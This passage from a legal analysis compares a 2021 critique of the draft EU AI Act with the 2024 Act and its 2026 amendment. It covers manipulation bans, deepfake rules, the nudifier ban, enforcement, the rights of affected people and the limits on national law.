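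Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's concern about infrastructure still applies, because even an authorised search requires cameras and software that the police could later use for something else. Member states may adopt stricter rules or refuse to allow live identification at all. The biometric objections have been partly addressed, with most of the progress on authorisation.

### How narrow should a ban be?

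There is a good case for keeping the bans narrow, because no safeguard makes a banned practice lawful, whereas a provider of a high-risk system can comply by improving its data or adding human oversight. The European Commission argues that the bans should be interpreted narrowly because violating them interferes most with other people's freedom and carries the highest fines.

It also gives examples of what a broad ban on manipulation would cover, such as a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking and security training that sends employees fake phishing messages. Both influence people without their full awareness, but few would want to ban either. Governments had the same concern in 2026. Ireland, for example, supported a new ban on sexual deepfakes but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences, according to comments collected in the Council of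 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The argument depends on other rules covering systems that the bans do not. For scoring and emotion recognition they mostly will, because the European Commission expects most systems exempted from a ban to count as high-risk. However, the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

Manipulative systems that fall outside the bans don't count as high-risk just because they manipulate, unless they are meant to influence elections or votes. The Commission can't add them to the high-risk list, because it may add new uses only within the existing areas. For example, a companion app might keep lonely users talking for hours without causing significant harm. The Commission says that loneliness is not one of the social or economic situations protected by the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, though the general manipulation ban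 might cover the app. If that ban doesn't apply either, the app's provider faces little under the Act beyond disclosure duties, and regulators have to rely on consumer and data protection law.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed to Canada's privacy law as an alternative to a harm test. That law allows companies to use personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Such a test would cover more practices, but it is poorly suited to a fine of €35 million, since companies should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. Bans this narrow would be easier to defend if the Act also treated manipulation as a high-risk area.

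### Emotion recognition and deepfakes

The draft required only disclosure for some practices. For example, a shop that used cameras to read its customers' emotions would have had to tell them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius couldn't work out what this added, because data protection law already required the shop to inform people whenever it processed their personal data. Perhaps the Commission had in mind systems whose developers claim to process no personal data, such as one from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for analysing audiences in shops. In that case the draft would have supported a disputed reading of data protection law.

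Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's deeper objection was that disclosure is the wrong remedy for emotion recognition, because the technology may not work and telling people about it doesn't make it more accurate. A 2019 review of the psychological research had concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl.

The 2024 Act partly addresses this criticism. It bans emotion recognition at work and in education, where people can least easily refuse it, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Elsewhere, it classifies emotion recognition as high-risk and regulates it mainly through risk management and a duty to notify people. A shop may therefore still infer customers' emotions from their faces if it tells them and complies with other law. The European Commission considers it manipulative for a company to secretly infer consumers' emotions in order to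 offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy, but the Act's ban on manipulation also requires significant harm.

The draft's deepfake rule required users to disclose that an image, recording or video was artificial if it resembled existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked what harm this was supposed to prevent. Consumer law already dealt with most misleading advertising. The duty might apply to a company that generated a bland picture of a boardroom for its website, although ordinary stock photos rarely show the real business either. A professional who used AI to sharpen a blurred photograph might not know that the software had invented some of the detail, and so could not disclose it.

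Article 50 of the 2024 Act keeps the duty for deployers to disclose deep fakes and uses nearly the same definition, so the boardroom picture is still a doubtful case. It relaxes the duty for evidently artistic or satirical work. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The most useful change is that providers must now mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way. This helps with the sharpened photograph, because the company adding the mark knows how the software works. Standard editing is exempt, however, and providers may disagree about what that covers.

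These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The law firm Cobalt's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, mentions Commission guidelines and a voluntary code of practice on marking. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes the guidelines as a draft. Following the code does not bring a presumption of conformity, and if the Commission finds the code inadequate, it may set common rules itself.

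### The ban on nudifier apps

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted in 2021 that labelling a deepfake as fake would only partially help the person it depicts. Sexual deepfakes are the clearest example, because a woman whose colleague circulates a fake nude picture of her gains almost nothing from a caption saying that it is fake.

The 2026 amendment replaced disclosure with a ban for two kinds of AI-generated sexual material. From 2 December 2026, the European Union prohibits AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a lawful reason, such as a criminal investigation.

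The ban works differently for providers and deployers. A provider breaks it by selling an app whose purpose is to undress people in photographs. A provider of a general image generator breaks it if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as filters or training the model to refuse, and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures from it without significant technical changes. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The ban doesn't cover accidental output or cartoonish depictions.

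This ban is better drafted than those on manipulation. An authority doesn't have to prove significant harm in each case, because the law treats the lack of consent as enough. The ban also directly addresses vendors who sell a general-purpose tool and blame the customer, an evasion that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in 2021. The Act itself contains the vendor's duty here, whereas the corresponding duty for the manipulation bans appears mainly in non-binding guidelines. The ban has applied for only a few days, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

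### Who provides a Twitter bot?

The draft made a bot's provider responsible for disclosing that the bot is a machine. California's 2018 bot law instead targeted anyone who used a bot to mislead people about a purchase or a vote. Critics of such laws feared that authorities would have to unmask anonymous speakers to enforce them. The Commission's approach largely avoided this problem, but it made the identity of the provider very important.

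Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius questioned how the draft Act's disclosure duty would apply to GPT-3. A duty on OpenAI might have meant ending every text with "#bot", or training a model with 175 billion parameters to disclose that it is a bot. The 2024 Act answers part of the question by separating the model from the system. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an AI agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the model and the agent are regulated separately and may have different providers. OpenAI, as the provider of GPT-3, would have to document the model and inform the companies that build on it. A company that turned GPT-3 into a Twitter bot and ran the bot under its own name would be the provider of the system and would have to make the bot disclose what it is.

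The marking duty is close to the "#bot" label that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought unworkable, but the mark must be machine-readable and need not be visible to people. The Act also requires the marking to be reliable only as far as is technically feasible. This matters for tweets, because 280 characters leave little room to hide a detectable pattern. The duty falls on the system's provider, though the recitals allow the model's developer to build in the marking.

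The rules on supply-chain responsibility help less, because they concern high-risk systems and a Twitter bot is not normally one. They matter more to the firm with the CV-screening software, which it might build on someone else's model. The 2026 amendment requires the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation and disclose known limitations, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not make that change. These duties, too, start in December 2027.

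Lawmakers kept the distinction between provider and user, but the Act does not settle the hardest version of the GPT-3 example, in which someone types a few instructions into a ready-made tool and lets it post on their behalf. That person might be using a system or creating one. The question comes up more often now that tools can plan and post by themselves, yet according to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on AI agents as of early 2026. The criticism has been partly addressed, more for companies that build products on a model than for people who only configure one.

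## Enforcement, affected people and limits on national law

### Product inspectors in the welfare office

The 2021 draft left enforcement to market surveillance authorities, which also remove dangerous toys from sale. It gave them powers over users of AI by treating those users as firms in the supply chain. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this extended product law too far. The same authorities would have to look for undisclosed deepfakes on social networks, decide whether an app manipulates its customers and examine how a welfare office scores claimants.

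The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires data protection authorities to be independent, but the draft contained no such guarantee for market surveillance authorities in general. A public body such as a welfare office might therefore be inspected by another part of the government. The Commission also estimated that each member state would need between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff to enforce the whole law, when the larger data protection authorities had hundreds. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this estimate "dangerously optimistic".

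Article 70 of the 2024 Act requires the national authorities to act independently and impartially. Member states must give them adequate money and enough staff with expertise in AI, data protection and fundamental rights, but the Act sets no minimum number of staff. For high-risk systems used in policing, migration and the courts, the supervisor must be a data protection authority or an equally independent body. This rule does not cover welfare, so a government agency may still inspect the welfare office. Each member state also decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies.

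The rules on national authorities have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Almost a year later, the European Union still cited delays in setting up these authorities as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

The 2026 amendment partly addressed the criticism of enforcement by moving some of the hardest cases from national inspectors to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. With some exceptions, it also supervises systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a firm's average daily income or turnover. A specialised office is better suited to dealing with manipulation on a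 social network than inspectors of products such as lifts. However, it is still part of the EU's executive, and the amendment's promise of "adequate resources" does not include a figure.

### A rejected applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a job, the CV-screening software ranks her near the bottom, and the employer rejects her. She suspects that the software penalises career breaks, which would disadvantage women.

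The 2021 draft gave people affected by an employer's AI system no right to complain to an authority, and no right to sue the employer or the system's provider for breaking the rules. Consumer groups could not complain on their behalf. The employer had to report new risks to the provider, and the provider had to report them to the authority, so the authority would hear mainly from the firms it was supervising. Only those with duties under the draft, such as these firms, could challenge an authority's decision, so nobody could contest weak enforcement. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw one possible way around these limits, which was to cite the draft's standards in an ordinary national claim for damages.

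Data protection law gave her more rights. She could ask the employer for her data, complain to the data protection authority and go to court if the authority failed to act. A non-profit organisation could represent her. The General Data Protection Regulation also restricts significant decisions made by a machine alone. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, and the same reasoning could apply to a CV score. The restriction would still not apply if the employer's recruiters genuinely weighed the score against other evidence.

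The right to complain does not guarantee action. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius themselves describe data protection enforcement as slow to the point of paralysis. They value complaints because an individual can make a regulator address an issue it would rather avoid. In *Schrems* (2015), one Facebook user's complaint led the Court to strike down the EU's main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States.

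Article 85 of the 2024 Act lets "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority (Springlex, *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*). This is broader than the equivalent right in data protection law, because a trade union or campaign group can complain without having been affected. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account and follow its own procedures. The Act gives the complainant no right to a decision, or to a court order if the authority does nothing.

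Article 85 requires little more than EU law already did in 2021, when authorities needed procedures for following up complaints but could treat them like any other source of information. The 2026 amendment did not change the article's wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* confirms. It did require the AI Office to tell national authorities within four months whether it will act on a suspected infringement they refer, but no such deadline applies to complaints from the public.

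Article 86 is more useful to the applicant. If the decision significantly affects her and she believes it harms her fundamental rights, she is entitled to a clear explanation from the employer of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a human made the final choice, so the employer can't avoid it by having a recruiter approve the ranking. The explanation could help her sue for discrimination. Before Article 86, applicants had difficulty gathering enough facts to bring a case. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence of discrimination.

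A job applicant may have to wait for the right to an explanation. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring software as high-risk don't start until December 2027. Until then, an employer can argue that it owes no explanation. After that date, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Under the 2026 amendment, one copy sold before the deadline exempts later copies of the same model. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 that was first sold in 2027 and have none of the high-risk duties. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

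An equality body might achieve more than the applicant could alone, because bias that shows up across thousands of applications is rarely visible in one. Article 77 originally allowed such bodies to demand the documentation required by the Act directly from companies. The 2026 amendment sends these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents "without undue delay". Equality bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws, and under the Act they can still ask for a technical test if the documents are insufficient. This spares companies duplicate requests but makes equality bodies dependent on an authority that may be short of staff.

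Article 110 allows consumer organisations to bring collective actions over breaches of the Act. It could help the users of a manipulative shopping app, but a job applicant is hard to class as a consumer. The Act itself also gives no right to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to prove harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The criticism has been partly addressed, since the applicant can now complain and, eventually, demand an explanation, but she still can't make the authority act.

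### What the employer has to do

The 2021 draft required the provider to design a high-risk system so that people could oversee it, but the user only had to follow the provider's instructions. If the CV-screening firm's instructions required little oversight, perhaps because strict ones might put off customers, the employer could leave the software almost unsupervised without breaking the law.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found this odd and pointed out that an earlier version, dated January 2021 and later leaked, had been stricter. It would have required organisational measures so that the people overseeing a system could reject its output "without any reason to fear negative consequences", and users would have had to follow them. The published proposal dropped these requirements, emphasised the user's discretion instead, and mentioned competence, training and authority only in a recital.

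The 2024 Act moved those words into a binding duty. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and make sure any input data it controls is relevant. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them, and inform its workers before using one on them.

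Article 14 of the adopted text says the provider must make it possible for overseers to override the system, and must help them stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Neither article restores the protection from the leaked version. A recruiter may have the authority to overrule the ranking, but she will probably use it rarely if her manager wants 500 applications processed by Friday.

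The 2026 amendment also weakened a more general duty on training. Employers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop this understanding, and the law expressly does not require them to guarantee any particular level.

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, which had no counterpart in the 2021 draft. Before using a high-risk system, an organisation covered by the article must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if the risks materialise. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that screens job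 applicants with AI must therefore do the assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same software need not. The 2026 amendment lets organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessments but does not change who is covered. The Act's text now largely addresses the criticism of users' duties, though these duties also do not apply until December 2027.

### The public database

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius liked the draft's plan for a public database of high-risk systems, which resembled the EU's register of medical devices. Without the database, inspectors would struggle to find these systems. Journalists and campaigners could also search it for illegal ones. Providers would have to upload their instructions for use, except for systems in policing, migration and border control. A company that built a hiring tool for its own HR department would have to register it too.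 Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected some companies to challenge this in court by claiming trade secrets. They also doubted that the database would achieve much if people who found something wrong had no right to complain.

The 2024 Act gives people the right to complain and requires public authorities, but not private employers, to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database. A job applicant could therefore look up CV-screening software in the database, but not find out there which companies use it. Entries on policing and migration go into a section closed to the public.

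Some providers can avoid the high-risk rules through Article 6(3), the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. The system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement
- prepare for a later assessment

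Software that only converts CVs into a common format could qualify, unlike the CV-screening software, which profiles applicants.

A provider doesn't need an authority's approval before using the exemption. It documents its reasoning, registers the system and starts selling it. An authority can later overrule the decision, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Registration is important because it may be the only sign to outsiders that a provider has used the exemption.

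In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing registration for systems that providers have judged exempt from the high-risk rules. Parliament and the Council kept it, describing it in the amendment's recitals as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. But they removed two items from the form: the provider's short summary of why the system is not high-risk, and the list of member states where it is available. The public can still see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not its reasons, so the database is now least informative about these systems. Authorities can ask for the full assessment.

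### A law that could forbid other laws

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also worried that the draft might restrict what national parliaments could do. EU law can either set a minimum standard and let member states go further, or set a standard they may not exceed, which lawyers call maximum harmonisation. For example, if a trampoline meets such a standard, France can't keep it out by demanding a thicker safety net.

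Maximum harmonisation applies only within the field that the EU law covers. EU toy law sets requirements for largely the same products that it covers. The 2021 draft laid down harmonised rules for "AI systems" in general, and its definition included systems using logic or statistics, so most software had some feature that fell under it. Almost all of the draft's duties concerned the much smaller high-risk class. Member states might therefore lose the power to regulate thousands of systems for which the EU had made practically no rules. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this a "cliff edge" and thought it might make the law deregulate more than it regulated.

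Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the draft fully harmonised the rules on selling AI, so a country that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems sold there would need the Commission's approval under a narrow exception in the EU treaties. It was less clear whether the draft also harmonised the rules on using AI, because earlier laws of this kind had not regulated what customers did with a product after installing it.

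The closest precedent concerned cigarette packets. In 2014 the EU adopted a directive on tobacco products that set rules for health warnings and left member states free to require plain packaging. Philip Morris and other tobacco companies challenged it. Their argument ran as follows:

1. The EU had based the directive on its power to improve the internal market.
2. A law with that basis must allow products that comply with it to be sold across the EU.
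3. If member states could add stricter packaging rules, a packet that complied with the directive could still be illegal in some countries.
4. The directive therefore failed to do what its legal basis required, and was invalid.

The Court of Justice rejected the challenge in *Philip Morris* (2016), but it did not reject the second step. It held that the directive harmonised only some aspects of packaging, so member states could add rules on the others. The directive's wording supported this reading, since it referred to "certain aspects" of labelling and packaging and expressly allowed further national measures.

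The draft AI Act had the same legal basis for most of its rules but lacked that wording. It preserved other national duties only for users of high-risk systems, so it gave no such protection to national rules on systems not classed as high-risk. A court that wanted to protect national laws would have had less text to rely on than in *Philip Morris*.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius provide part of a good reply to this argument. They note that product laws don't usually harmonise matters on which they impose no requirements. A court could apply the same principle to AI and conclude that the EU had harmonised only the rules on banned practices, high-risk systems and disclosure. National rules on everything else would then remain valid unless they breached the general law on free trade.

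### What the 2024 Act leaves to member states

Lawmakers narrowed the Act's scope by changing the definition of AI. In the final text, an AI system must infer how to produce its output, and the recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. This partly protects one of the article's examples, a French law that requires public bodies to disclose their use of algorithms in decisions about individuals. The Act no longer covers a program that calculates a housing benefit from a fixed formula, so France can regulate it freely. The Act still covers a system that has learned from past cases to flag suspicious claims.

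Article 2(11) of the Act also explicitly allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better when employers use AI. This permission is broad, but it may not cover people who have only applied for a job. Another provision explicitly allows member states to adopt stricter rules on police use of biometric identification.

The Act no longer prevents such laws, but a company can still challenge them under the treaties' rules on free movement, which rank above any regulation. The Court has treated limits on the use of a product as trade barriers when they leave people with little reason to buy it. In *Viking* and *Laval* (2007), it put free movement ahead of industrial action by trade unions. A government can defend its law on public interest grounds but has to show that the law is proportionate.

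Recital 9 offers the best protection for other national laws. Under this recital, the Act does not affect national laws limiting the use of AI if they pursue legitimate aims "other than those pursued by this Regulation". Examples include labour law and the protection of minors, provided the rules are not specific to AI. However, a recital can guide a court but can't override the Act's articles, and recital 1 supports the opposite reading, since it describes the Act as preventing national restrictions "unless explicitly authorised".

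The exception is also narrower than it looks. The Act's own aims include health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and environmental protection, which cover most of the reasons a parliament might have for restricting AI. A national carbon limit, the article's example, would be hard to defend as pursuing a different aim, and recital 9 mentions limits on use but not on sale. Such a limit would therefore be at least as difficult to justify under the final text as under the draft.

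Italy tested these limits with Law 132/2025, which took effect in October 2025. Lawyers and other professionals may use AI only to support their work and must tell their clients about it. Children under 14 need parental consent to use AI. Much of this concerns systems outside the high-risk class. In November 2024, the Commission had sent Italy a detailed opinion asking for changes to bring the bill into line with the Act. The final law contains a clause stating that it creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the Act.

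That clause suggests the Italian parliament took the risk of conflict seriously. The clause may also protect the rules on professionals, which a court could treat as regulating how lawyers deal with clients rather than AI. The consent rule for children is harder to explain that way because it applies specifically to AI, although recital 9 mentions protecting minors as an aim.

The narrower reading of the Act now seems more likely to prevail for national rules on the use of AI, because recital 9 makes sense only if some of those rules survive. For rules on which AI systems companies may sell, the article's argument is still strong. The explicit exceptions strengthen it slightly, since a company can argue that lawmakers would have written an exception wherever they wanted to leave member states free. The Act partly addresses the criticism, most clearly for workers and for simple software that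 no longer counts as AI.
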